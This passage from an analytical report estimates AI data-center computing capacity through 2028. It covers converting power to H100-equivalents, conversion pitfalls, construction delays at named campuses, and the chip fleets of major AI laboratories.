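| Rubin | 4.0 | 17.5 | 1,800 | 8.84 | 2.82 | 2.02 |
| TPUv7 | 2.31 | 4.61 | about 1,000 | 2.33 | 1.34 | 1.12 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.30 | about 500 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
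| Trainium3 | 0.67 | 2.52 | – | 1.27 | – | – |

The two columns on the right apply the factor of 1.74 to every chip. The last column uses a peak PUE of 1.4 for Nvidia's chips and 1.2 for Google's and Amazon's. PUE depends on the building, not the chip, so a gigawatt of GB200 chips at a hyperscaler's site would come to about 1.0 million H100e.

A newer chip doesn't always provide more H100e per gigawatt. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but uses 200 W more, so a gigawatt of B300 chips provides 14% fewer H100e. Its improvements are in 4-bit speed and memory. Trainium3 is almost twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit calculations but no faster in 16-bit ones. Its power consumption is uncertain, but a gigawatt of Trainium3 chips provides more H100e than a gigawatt of Trainium2 chips unless each Trainium3 uses more than about 970 W.

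The factor of 1.74 comes from a single product and fits others only approximately. Andy Sun's online comparison of Nvidia systems cites published figures of 14.3 kW for a server with eight B200 chips and about 120 kW for a GB200 rack. With the IT overhead of 1.14, those figures give 17% more IT power per B200 and 9% less per GB200 than the table assumes. The TPUv7 figure could be further off. If Google's 10 MW already included power for the rest of the servers, the factor of 1.74 would count that power twice, and the correct value would be about 1.7 million H100e per gigawatt of facility power.

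### One gigawatt of GB200 chips, then of Rubin

Suppose a company announces a site with 1 GW of facility power and fills it with GB200 chips.

1. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the IT power is 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 MW.
2. Each chip needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 W of IT power.
3. The site can therefore run 714 MW ÷ 2,088 W = 342,000 chips.
4. Their combined speed is 342,000 × 5e15 = 1.71e21 FLOP/s, and dividing by 1.979e15 gives 0.86 million H100e.

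Starting from the 120 kW rack instead gives 0.95 million.

Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's Abilene site, 824 MW of IT power and 1,019,000 H100e, come to 1.24 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, compared with 1.21 million in the example. If all the chips are GB200s, there are about 403,000 of them, with 2,043 W of IT power each. Both per-gigawatt numbers use Epoch AI's overhead figures, so the close match mostly confirms the arithmetic. But there is some outside evidence for Abilene because Crusoe, the developer, has published information on the site's power capacity and number of GPUs.

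Even at this well-documented site, the power is not known exactly. Epoch AI's six estimates of the facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW. An analyst who had only the highest estimate would put the site's computing power 29% higher.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus provides a similar check for Trainium. Epoch AI's figures for the site come to 0.79 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, close to the table's 0.75 million for Trainium2.

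A gigawatt data center filled with Rubin chips has the same 714 MW of IT power. Each chip needs 1,800 × 1.74 = 3,132 W, so the data center can power only 228,000 of them. At 8.84 H100e each, they provide 2.0 million H100e, 2.3 times the result for GB200.

The Rubin result is much less certain. The reseller Scan's listing *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* gives about 24 kW for an eight-chip server, or 3,000 W of server power per chip, which lowers the result to 1.85 million H100e per gigawatt. But Nvidia claims that a 100 MW "AI factory" can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which would be 3.5 million H100e per gigawatt. Nvidia doesn't say whether the 100 MW is facility or IT power. If it is IT power, the figure falls to 2.5 million at a peak PUE of 1.4. Nvidia also described to investors a campus in Ohio with about 1.5 million GPUs in 4.25 GW, which would have 3.1 million H100e per gigawatt if all the GPUs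 were Rubin packages.

Nvidia's 100 MW claim leaves 2,500 W per chip for everything, which is less than the server alone uses per chip at its peak, according to Scan. The claim is for a data center design with a feature called MaxLPS, so Nvidia may be assuming that chips run below their maximum power or rarely reach it at the same time. The site would then hold more chips, but they couldn't all run at peak speed at once, so H100e would overstate what they can do. Two million H100e per gigawatt is a reasonable central value for Rubin, with about three million as the upper end.

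### Errors of a factor of two or more

The next table shows what common mistakes do to the GB200 example, where the correct answer is 0.86 million H100e.

| Mistake | Result (million H100e) | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Using the 8-bit speed with sparsity | 1.73 | 2× too high |
| Using the dense 4-bit speed | 1.73 | 2× too high |
| Using the 4-bit speed with sparsity | 3.46 | 4× too high |
| Using the 16-bit speed | 0.43 | 2× too low |
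| Giving each chip the speed of a two-chip superchip | 1.73 | 2× too high |
| Treating the gigawatt as IT power | 1.21 | 1.4× too high |
| Dividing the gigawatt by chip power alone | 2.11 | 2.4× too high |
| Assuming GB200 chips in a building that will have Rubin | 0.86 instead of 2.02 | 2.3× too low |

Sparsity is especially likely to cause errors because Nvidia has changed how it reports speeds. Its 8-bit figure for the GB200 includes sparsity, while its 8-bit figure for Rubin does not. Comparing the two published figures, 10 and 17.5 PFLOP/s, makes Rubin look 1.75 times as fast, but its dense speed is 3.5 times as high. Rubin's most prominent figure, 50 PFLOP/s, is a 4-bit speed with sparsity, and using it would make each chip seem equivalent to 25 H100s instead of 9. Halving a sparse speed doesn't always give the dense speed. AWS lists Trainium2 at 5.2 PFLOP/s with sparsity and 1.3 without,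 a factor of four.

The total speed given for a whole system can also be a 4-bit speed without this being obvious. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Google's network can link over 134,000 of its new TPU 8t chips to deliver more than 1,700 exaFLOP/s (1.7e21 FLOP/s). That is 12.7 PFLOP/s per chip, which is the chip's 4-bit speed and double its 8-bit speed. The total therefore has to be halved before dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives about 430,000 H100e. Without the halving, the result would be about 860,000.

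Miscounting chips is just as easy. A GB200 NVL72 rack contains 36 GB200 superchips, each with two AI chips, for a total of 72. If a trade report mentions 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", the number usually refers to individual AI chips, in Epoch AI's experience. Reading it as 50,000 superchips would double the computing power, and reading it as racks would multiply it by 72. Rubin racks have been called both NVL144, which counts dies, and NVL72, which counts packages, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the chip. The best way to check the count is to divide the rack's total speed by the number of chips. Nvidia lists a Rubin rack at 1,260 PFLOP/s of dense 8-bit speed, which comes to 17.5 PFLOP/s per chip only if the rack is counted as 72 chips.

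Confusing IT power with facility power is a smaller mistake, which puts an estimate off by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The error becomes serious when the estimate also leaves out the rest of the server. A GB200 chip uses 1,200 W by itself, but the site needs 2,923 W of facility power for each one.

For 2028, the choice of chip matters at least as much as any of these. Much of the equipment installed that year should be Rubin or newer, so using today's average H100e per gigawatt for new buildings would give far too low a result. Using Rubin's value for the whole fleet would give too high a result, because many buildings that opened in 2025 and 2026 will still contain Blackwell chips. It is better to convert each building separately, based on when it opens. Epoch AI does this for existing sites by looking at which chips the owner was buying one quarter earlier. For example, it assumes a mix of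 TPUv6e and TPUv7 for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

Projections for future Google and Amazon chips also need to distinguish 8-bit from 4-bit performance. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to twice the performance per watt for Google's eighth generation. But the 8-bit speed implied for the TPU 8t is about 6.3 PFLOP/s, only 37% above the TPUv7's, so part of the claimed gain may come from the switch to 4-bit numbers. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports that Amazon is aiming for at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit performance with Trainium4, but only three times its 8-bit performance. Because H100e is based on 8-bit performance, a Trainium4 chip would be worth about 3.8 H100s.

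### What H100e leaves out

H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed. A chip also has to read numbers from its memory and exchange results with other chips, and if either is too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle.

Memory speed can limit how fast a chip generates text. To produce a token (a word or part of a word), a model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, and the chip must first read those parameters from memory. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second, so at 8 bits per parameter it performs up to 591 operations in the time it takes to read one parameter. It must therefore process about 300 tokens at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. A Rubin chip needs between 400 and 460, and a Trainium2 chip about 220. Serving many users together helps, but the chip must also read separate data for each user's conversation, so memory can still be the limit on a busy system when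 conversations are long.

| Chip | Memory speed (TB/s) | Memory speed per H100e (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| GB200 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Rubin | 19.2–22 | 2.2–2.5 |
| TPUv7 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Trainium2 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Trainium3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The table gives a range for Rubin because Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet listed 22 TB/s and its product page lists 19.2 TB/s. With either figure, Rubin has the least memory speed per H100e of any chip in the table, and Trainium2 has the most. Measured by memory speed alone, a Trainium2 chip would be worth 0.87 H100s instead of 0.66, and a Rubin chip would be worth about 6 instead of 9. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity to serve users by memory speed instead of H100e could therefore give a substantially different result.

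Training is less sensitive to memory speed because each step processes a very large number of tokens together. Communication between chips matters more in training, since thousands of them have to combine their results after every step. Network speed per H100e has fallen with each generation, even though speed per chip has risen. Within a server or rack, an H100 can exchange 0.9 TB per second with its neighbors, a GB200 1.8 TB and a Rubin chip 3.0 to 3.6 TB. Per H100e, Rubin's rate is less than half the H100's.

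The number of chips that can communicate at these speeds has grown, though, from eight in an H100 server to 72 in a GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis considers this the reason GB200 racks serve large mixture-of-experts models so well. These models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their parts can be spread over dozens of chips without using the slower network between racks.

Google now makes separate chips for training (the TPU 8t) and inference (the TPU 8i). The 8t has a 4-bit speed of 12.6 PFLOP/s. The 8i reaches only 10.1 PFLOP/s, but its memory is about 30% faster, and data cross a group of 1,024 chips in at most 7 steps, compared with 16 in the older network layout. Measured in H100e, the 8i would be the weaker chip, although Google designed it to be the better one for inference.

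The choice of 8-bit numbers may also become outdated before the end of 2028. Nvidia lists Rubin's dense 4-bit training speed as 35 PFLOP/s, twice its 8-bit speed. If laboratories learn to train their largest models mainly in 4-bit formats, a Rubin fleet could do up to twice as much training as one would estimate from its H100e. Chips without faster 4-bit arithmetic, such as the H100 and Trainium3, would gain little.

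## Estimating when a data center will be running

The conversions above give a site's computing power once all of it is running. Getting the date wrong can distort a projection as much as getting the conversions wrong. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a projection that assumes every site opens four months earlier than it does will be 36% too high. Companies announce opening dates, but they choose which milestone to announce, so an independent estimate has to start from what can be seen at the site.

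### From cleared land to a full campus

The evidence Epoch AI can use differs from stage to stage.

| Milestone | Satellite and drone images | Permits and other filings | Company statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Visible in free, low-resolution images | Address, owner, number of planned buildings | Start dates, sometimes later than the first clearing |
| Roof complete | Visible in the same images | Blueprints | Seldom any |
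| Cooling and power equipment | Visible at high resolution | Number and size of generators and turbines | Sometimes a total in megawatts |
| First operation | Finished equipment, parked cars, heat in infrared video | Due dates for interior work | A date, with varying definitions of "operational" |
| 1 GW of facility power | Enough finished buildings and equipment | Planned capacity | Megawatts delivered, sometimes exaggerated |
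| Full campus | Little until builders clear the remaining land | Planned total, often the best evidence | Very large totals, few dates |

Estimates of build time depend on what counts as the start of construction. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) says construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. But satellite images show land being cleared in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts the seven buildings as running from June 2025, 16 months later. The article also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were open. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports that Microsoft described its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in the same words in June 2026. At the time, one of that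 campus's eleven planned buildings was running.

Permits are most useful for estimating a site's planned size. Data centers need air quality permits because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the permits list each generator's capacity. Together, the generators can often carry the site's peak load, though this is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Dates in filings can be too early. According to one filing, Building 4 at Abilene would be finished by late March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it started running in late May.

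The date a data center starts running is hard to determine from overhead images. By default, Epoch AI assumes it is 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to finish the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI doesn't count the data center as running until there is evidence of both.

The 150-day interval looks optimistic. At New Carlisle, one building had its roof by 10 May 2025 and was running by 23 December, 227 days later. Another took 178 days, and Building 4 at Abilene took about 239. These intervals are rough, because an image shows only that a roof was finished by a certain date, and the dates of first operation are also estimates. When power is late, the roof's completion date is almost no help in predicting when the building will open. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana had two finished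 roofs in April 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to run until January 2028.

Infrared video can show whether a data center is running. At Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, a drone filmed six large tents full of computing equipment on 31 August 2026, and the roof vents of only four glowed. The gas plant next door was running at about 69% of its capacity, close to the 67% one would expect with four of six tents in use.

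### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can run. Epoch AI's cooling model is a regression on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Epoch AI then counts the units and converts their total capacity to IT power with the formula given earlier.

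For example, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis had 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that these could support 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing later described the first group of chips there as about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power". The two figures are close, although they measure slightly different things.

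The same cooling unit can provide anywhere from half to twice the cooling the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it. Actual errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These figures somewhat understate the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to the reference data after finding larger errors. The wider error range given earlier, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, is a better basis for a projection. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a factor of 1.4 equals about four and a half months of growth.

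The model doesn't work for standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. For New Carlisle, Anthropic's best-known site, Epoch AI therefore relies on permits, the dates when roofs went on, and statements such as one by the head of AWS in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running.

### Build times, and why campuses open in phases

The next table gives the months from land clearing to two later milestones. The dates come from Epoch AI's histories of Colossus 2, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*.

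| Site | Land clearing | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 | 29 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 | Not reached |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 | Not reached |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | 41 | Not reached |

Half of these campuses took well over two years to start running. Colossus 2 was exceptionally quick, partly because xAI began with an existing building and installed its own gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. It still took 16 months to reach 1 GW, rather than the 12 xAI had projected. The 41 months for Prometheus reflect a change of plan as well as the pace of construction, since Meta cleared its first land there before ChatGPT existed and has since added tents and rented buildings.

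Large campuses open in phases because they have many separate buildings and power arrives in stages. Abilene has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each. A 200 MW substation was enough for the first two, and the builders added a 1 GW substation for the others. Building 1 was fully running in September 2025 and Building 2 in December. Two more followed in May 2026, another two in September and the last two around the start of November. At Prometheus, each group of six tents can't start running until its own gas plant is ready.

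A projection should add each building's capacity when that building opens. Counting the whole Abilene site from the date its first building opened would have given eight times the real capacity in September 2025. Waiting until the site was complete would have left out 618 MW that was already running in October 2026.

### How Epoch AI's 2025 dates held up

On 4 November 2025, Epoch AI published the month it expected each of five campuses to reach 1 GW of facility power. Its newer site histories give IT power, so the table converts those figures to facility power using a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. For the other two sites, where the right ratio is less clear, the table shows results for both values.

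| Site | Expected date for 1 GW | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.09 GW on 23 March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW on 15 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 ("borderline") | 0.76–0.89 GW since June 2026, no growth projected | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.81–0.95 GW at the end of November 2026 | 8–14 months |
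| Abilene | July 2026 | 1.15 GW on 1 November 2026 | 4 months |

All five dates were too early, even though four were less than seven months away when Epoch AI published them. The delay for Prometheus is measured to the date when its planned expansion would take it past 1 GW, between January and July 2027. Abilene's date is less certain than it appears in the table, because Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings but gave no date for the last two, and Epoch AI extrapolated from earlier ones.

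A forecast can also miss because the site is too small. Fairwater Atlanta's second pair of buildings opened about three months later than expected, but the campus turned out to be too small to reach 1 GW. Epoch AI had flagged that risk by calling the campus borderline.

Epoch AI's dates were still much more accurate than some of the companies' own. Elon Musk announced on 17 January 2026 that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Satellite images showed about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW of IT power in February 2027.

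A schedule that Epoch AI published in June 2026 allows another, shorter test. The newer dates come from the site histories and from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, which logs changes to the database, and *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, which covers a campus in Mississippi that Anthropic may use.

| Expansion | June 2026 schedule | Newest date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 to 1.1 million H100e | 1 July 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Half a month early |
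| Abilene to 1.0 million | 1 November 2026 | 1 November 2026 | None |
| Lake Mariner to about 0.3 million | 31 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | None |
| New Carlisle to 0.8 million | 21 June 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus to about 0.8 million | 28 May 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 6 months |
| Madison to 0.5 million | 18 September 2026 | First quarter of 2028 | 15–18 months |

The results are better, but Epoch AI may have left its estimates for the two sites with no delay unchanged only because it had no new evidence. The Prometheus row is the most worrying. In June, Epoch AI recorded 0.76 million H100e as already running there, enough to make it the largest site in the world. After further images and the infrared video, it lowered its estimate to 0.42 million until the end of August. So the figures for "current" capacity can be too high by nearly a factor of two, and a projection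 that starts from them will have the same error.

### The missing buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be finished in September 2027 with the equivalent of 5 million H100s. The June 2026 schedule lists only 0.89 million, for February 2027, and has no later entry. A reader comparing the two might conclude that Microsoft had cut the project by more than 80%.

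The smaller figure covers only Buildings 1 and 2, with about 369 MW of IT power each. Epoch AI originally forecast two more very large buildings to the northwest. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) estimated a total of 3.3 GW for all four, and called the estimate more speculative than its others. By May 2026, satellite images showed that Microsoft had regraded the northwestern land for nine smaller buildings. The June schedule probably omitted them because Epoch AI had not yet estimated their size or opening date.

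Its July 2026 history includes them again. The whole campus should have 4.5 million H100e by May 2028, so the projection regains most of the computing power, but eight months later than before. The new buildings would provide 2.4 million H100e per gigawatt of IT power, twice as many as the old ones, so the estimate also depends on Microsoft filling them with newer chips.

The May 2028 date is based on little evidence. Epoch AI added two years, an average build time, to the month when it saw the grading. Building 1 on the same campus took 33 months from land clearing. If the nine new buildings took that long from May 2026, they would open in February 2029, and their 3.6 million H100e would not count toward any projection for the end of 2028.

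### How many projects are late?

Estimates of how many data centers are behind schedule vary widely. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, found in spring 2026 that about 40% of American AI data center projects due that year were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which relays the finding from the *Financial Times*, reports that projects involving Microsoft and OpenAI would miss their deadlines by more than three months. SynMax compares the progress visible in images with typical build times from the research group IIR Energy. It also found that construction had not started on 60% of the projects due in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. Four companies involved in the projects told the *Financial Times* that theirs were on schedule.

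The claim that half of 2026 capacity is canceled or delayed comes from figures by the data firm Sightline Climate. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports Sightline's finding that up to 11 GW of capacity planned for 2026 showed no sign of construction. A typical build takes 12 to 18 months, so most of that capacity could not open on time. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, with about 12 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction, and other outlets reported this as half of all data centers being canceled or delayed.

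In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros object that Sightline's list consists largely of speculative announcements. Their satellite data show that two cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that the large North American cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

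This answers Sightline well but doesn't contradict SynMax. SynMax measures how late projects are against the developers' published dates, while SemiAnalysis measures how much its own forecast has changed. If SemiAnalysis had already expected many developers to be late, 40% of sites could miss their dates without changing its total. A stable forecast can also be inaccurate, and half of 2026 still remained. Both companies sell data on construction delays. SynMax markets its figures to investors, as in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026), and SemiAnalysis sells a competing model.

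SynMax's 40% seems believable for individual sites, and possibly low for the very largest. Four of the five campuses in the November 2025 test missed even an outside estimate by three months or more. SynMax's earlier *Beyond the Hype* found delays affecting about 22% of the capacity due in 2025 and 2026, so the share has risen, though the earlier figure is a share of gigawatts rather than projects.

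Careful estimates of when a data center will be running can differ by 11 months or more, as they do for the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, which is to serve OpenAI. Its developer, Vantage, said the first building would open in the second half of 2026, and Epoch AI's June schedule projected that it would be running on 1 January 2027. Index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time* reports that SynMax estimated December 2027 at the earliest, because images from early April showed clear progress on only one of six planned buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no power online at the site in July 2026.

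SemiAnalysis starts to take an announced data center seriously when the developer has secured at least two of land, a source of power and permits, and preferably all three. Orders for equipment with long delivery times are further evidence. A projection for 2028 should leave out projects without these, because getting from buying land to opening can take more than four years.

### Power, permits and labor

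Finished data centers most often stand empty because they lack electricity. In several metropolitan areas, a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 GW, almost five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis believes 311 GW of this is for data centers that nobody will build. A state law now requires applicants to document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept supply cuts when the grid is short of power, and speculative applications have slowed.

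Many developers avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas, but turbines can take years to arrive and need air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental groups sued xAI for running turbines in Mississippi without permits. The state confirmed 46 temporary turbines on the site, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in images from May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A ruling against xAI could therefore remove capacity that is already running, including some that Anthropic rents.

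Stargate New Mexico, another OpenAI campus, shows how several of these problems can combine. The plan relied on two on-site gas plants, each designed to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger stricter review. State officials found they could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead, which emit far less but still need gas from a new pipeline. New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of its route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029, and Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking puts the site's completion in 2028.

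Most transformers and switchgear take more than a year to arrive. Several large manufacturers are sold out of their main product lines for the next three to four years, and the wait for one small transformer part is three to five years. Large cloud companies order before construction starts and pay in advance, so shortages hurt newer developers most. A site that already has its substation no longer faces this delay.

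Shortages of skilled workers contribute to the delays that SynMax found, and inexperienced builders underestimate the work inside the building. The developer DataOne planned to finish a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that the project took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast by industry standards. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the electrical and cooling systems took much longer.

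Local opposition has stopped many proposals but few buildings already under construction. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centers, and at least four counties in Indiana had adopted their own. None of those counties had a data center, and SemiAnalysis's forecast included at most early-stage projects there. A ban adopted in 2026 or 2027 would have little effect on sites that already have permits. It could have more effect on capacity due in late 2028, some of which still needs local approval.

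### Sites due by the end of 2028, and a delay allowance

The table lists the largest expansions on Epoch AI's schedule, with the newest figures for each site. Some figures come from the June 2026 schedule, two come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* and the log of changes, and Shackelford's date comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Each total includes buildings that are already running.

| Site | Total (million H100e) | Scheduled date |
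|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.8 | February 2027 |
| Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 | October 2027 |
| Abilene expansion (Microsoft) | 1.5 | November 2027 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids (possibly Meta) | 2.3 | November 2027 |
| Hyperion | 4.1 | January 2028 |
| Stargate UAE | 2.0 | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1.7 | March 2028 |
| Fort Wayne (Google) | 1.4 | April 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.5 | May 2028 |
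| Prometheus | 1.2 | July 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford | 3.6 | Fourth quarter of 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW of IT power | 2028 |

Several entries are less certain than they look. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, after deciding that the site would have fewer Rubin chips and that part of it would hold B300 chips. The June schedule also had 0.99 million H100e running there by mid-November 2026. That would have put the site third in Epoch AI's ranking at the end of that month, but it wasn't in the top five.

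The March 2028 date for New Carlisle is based on the foundations of several new buildings being visible in May 2026. Another entry in the same history describes the land as bare on 3 June. If that entry is right, the 22 months Epoch AI allows for construction should start later, and Anthropic can expect the capacity later too.

Hyperion could open earlier than scheduled. Two of its roofs are finished, and it should have grid power for a 1.8 GW load from December 2026, a year before the scheduled opening. Epoch AI took the opening date from a Meta blog post and treats all 4.1 million H100e as arriving on one day, but some buildings may well open during 2027. Those buildings would probably contain more Blackwell and fewer Rubin chips, so an earlier opening could mean less computing power in the end.

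The two tests above provide eleven comparisons between a scheduled date and a later one. The median delay is four months. In three cases the site was on time or slightly early, and in three it was at least eight months late or never reached the expected size. Four sites appear in both tests, so this is less evidence than eleven separate projects would give. The tests also looked at most nine months ahead. For dates in 2028, the state of construction should determine the allowance:

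| State of the buildings | Central delay | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs complete, power available or nearly so | 4 months | 0–8 months |
| Under construction, or complete but waiting for power | 8 months | 0–18 months |
| Cleared land only, or power plan unsettled | 12 months | 4 months to never |

The four-month delay comes directly from the tests. The longer delays are judgments based on the eight-month slip in Fairwater Wisconsin's projected schedule between November 2025 and July 2026, the 15 to 18 months at Madison, and the dispute over New Mexico.

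For a projection dated 1 January 2028, even the four-month allowance excludes everything scheduled after August 2027. That removes the Abilene expansion and the later stages of Goodnight and Cedar Rapids, roughly 4.5 million H100e. Most sites would be running by 31 December 2028 even with an eight-month delay. The main exclusions for that date are the nine new buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin, which a 12-month allowance pushes to May 2029, and Shackelford, unless some of its buildings open well before the campus is complete. Excluding these and the last tents at Prometheus reduces the table's total from 26 million H100e to about 19 million, or by 28%. New Mexico would also be excluded, but the total has no H100e figure for it.

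A quicker method for anyone without a list of sites is to delay the whole schedule by four months. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, this lowers projected capacity at any date by 26%, nearly the same as the result from the list. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, the reduction is 33%.

The allowance applies only to estimates based on construction. An estimate from chip sales already includes a lag between sale and first use, so adding the construction delay would count part of the wait twice. The 28% also does not apply to the world's total computing power, because Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46% of the AI computing capacity now running, with a range of 30% to 79%, and sites missing from it will also open by the end of 2028.

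## How much of the capacity one laboratory can use

Construction schedules and chip sales indicate how much computing power the whole industry will have. A laboratory can use only the part it owns or rents, so a projection for one laboratory has to start with its current capacity and add the capacity its contracts should provide.

### Present fleets

OpenAI is the only large laboratory that has published its electrical capacity over several years. It finished 2023 with about 0.2 GW, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. It also estimates the chip fleets of four competitors.

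| Laboratory | Fleet in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI estimate assumes that the company reported IT power. If OpenAI reported facility power instead, its fleet would be up to 30% smaller. Anthropic's capacity is less certain. OpenAI guessed in an internal memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, while 22V Research (2026) estimates 2 GW. Neither fleet includes the chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these would add about 25% to each.

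Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW at the end of 2026. OpenAI's spending provides a rough check. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when its capacity averaged about 1.25 GW, so a gigawatt cost it about $13 billion a year. Its contract with Oracle, described below, works out at the same price. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, which would rent an average of 3.8 GW at that price. Starting from 1.9 GW, it would end the year with about 5.8 GW. But rental prices have risen by around 30% in 2026, and if that increase applied to all of OpenAI's capacity, it would end the year with only 4 GW. If the added capacity is a mix of GB200 and B300 chips, 5–6 GW comes to between 5.0 and 6.7 million H100e.

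Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet. Compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which would pay for 1.7 GW at OpenAI's price. But Anthropic seems to have paid only about $8 billion per gigawatt in 2025, perhaps because Amazon's Trainium chips are cheap. At that price, the same money would pay for 2.8 GW. Anthropic would have to double or triple its fleet by December to reach 5–6 GW. Large deliveries planned by SpaceX and Amazon before then make this possible, but 5 GW looks more like an optimistic estimate than a central one.

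### Owners and users

Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that a laboratory that partners with a data center company usually reserves chips, network bandwidth and storage. Laboratories mostly don't buy the buildings, so the owner's total capacity is little guide to how much any one laboratory can use.

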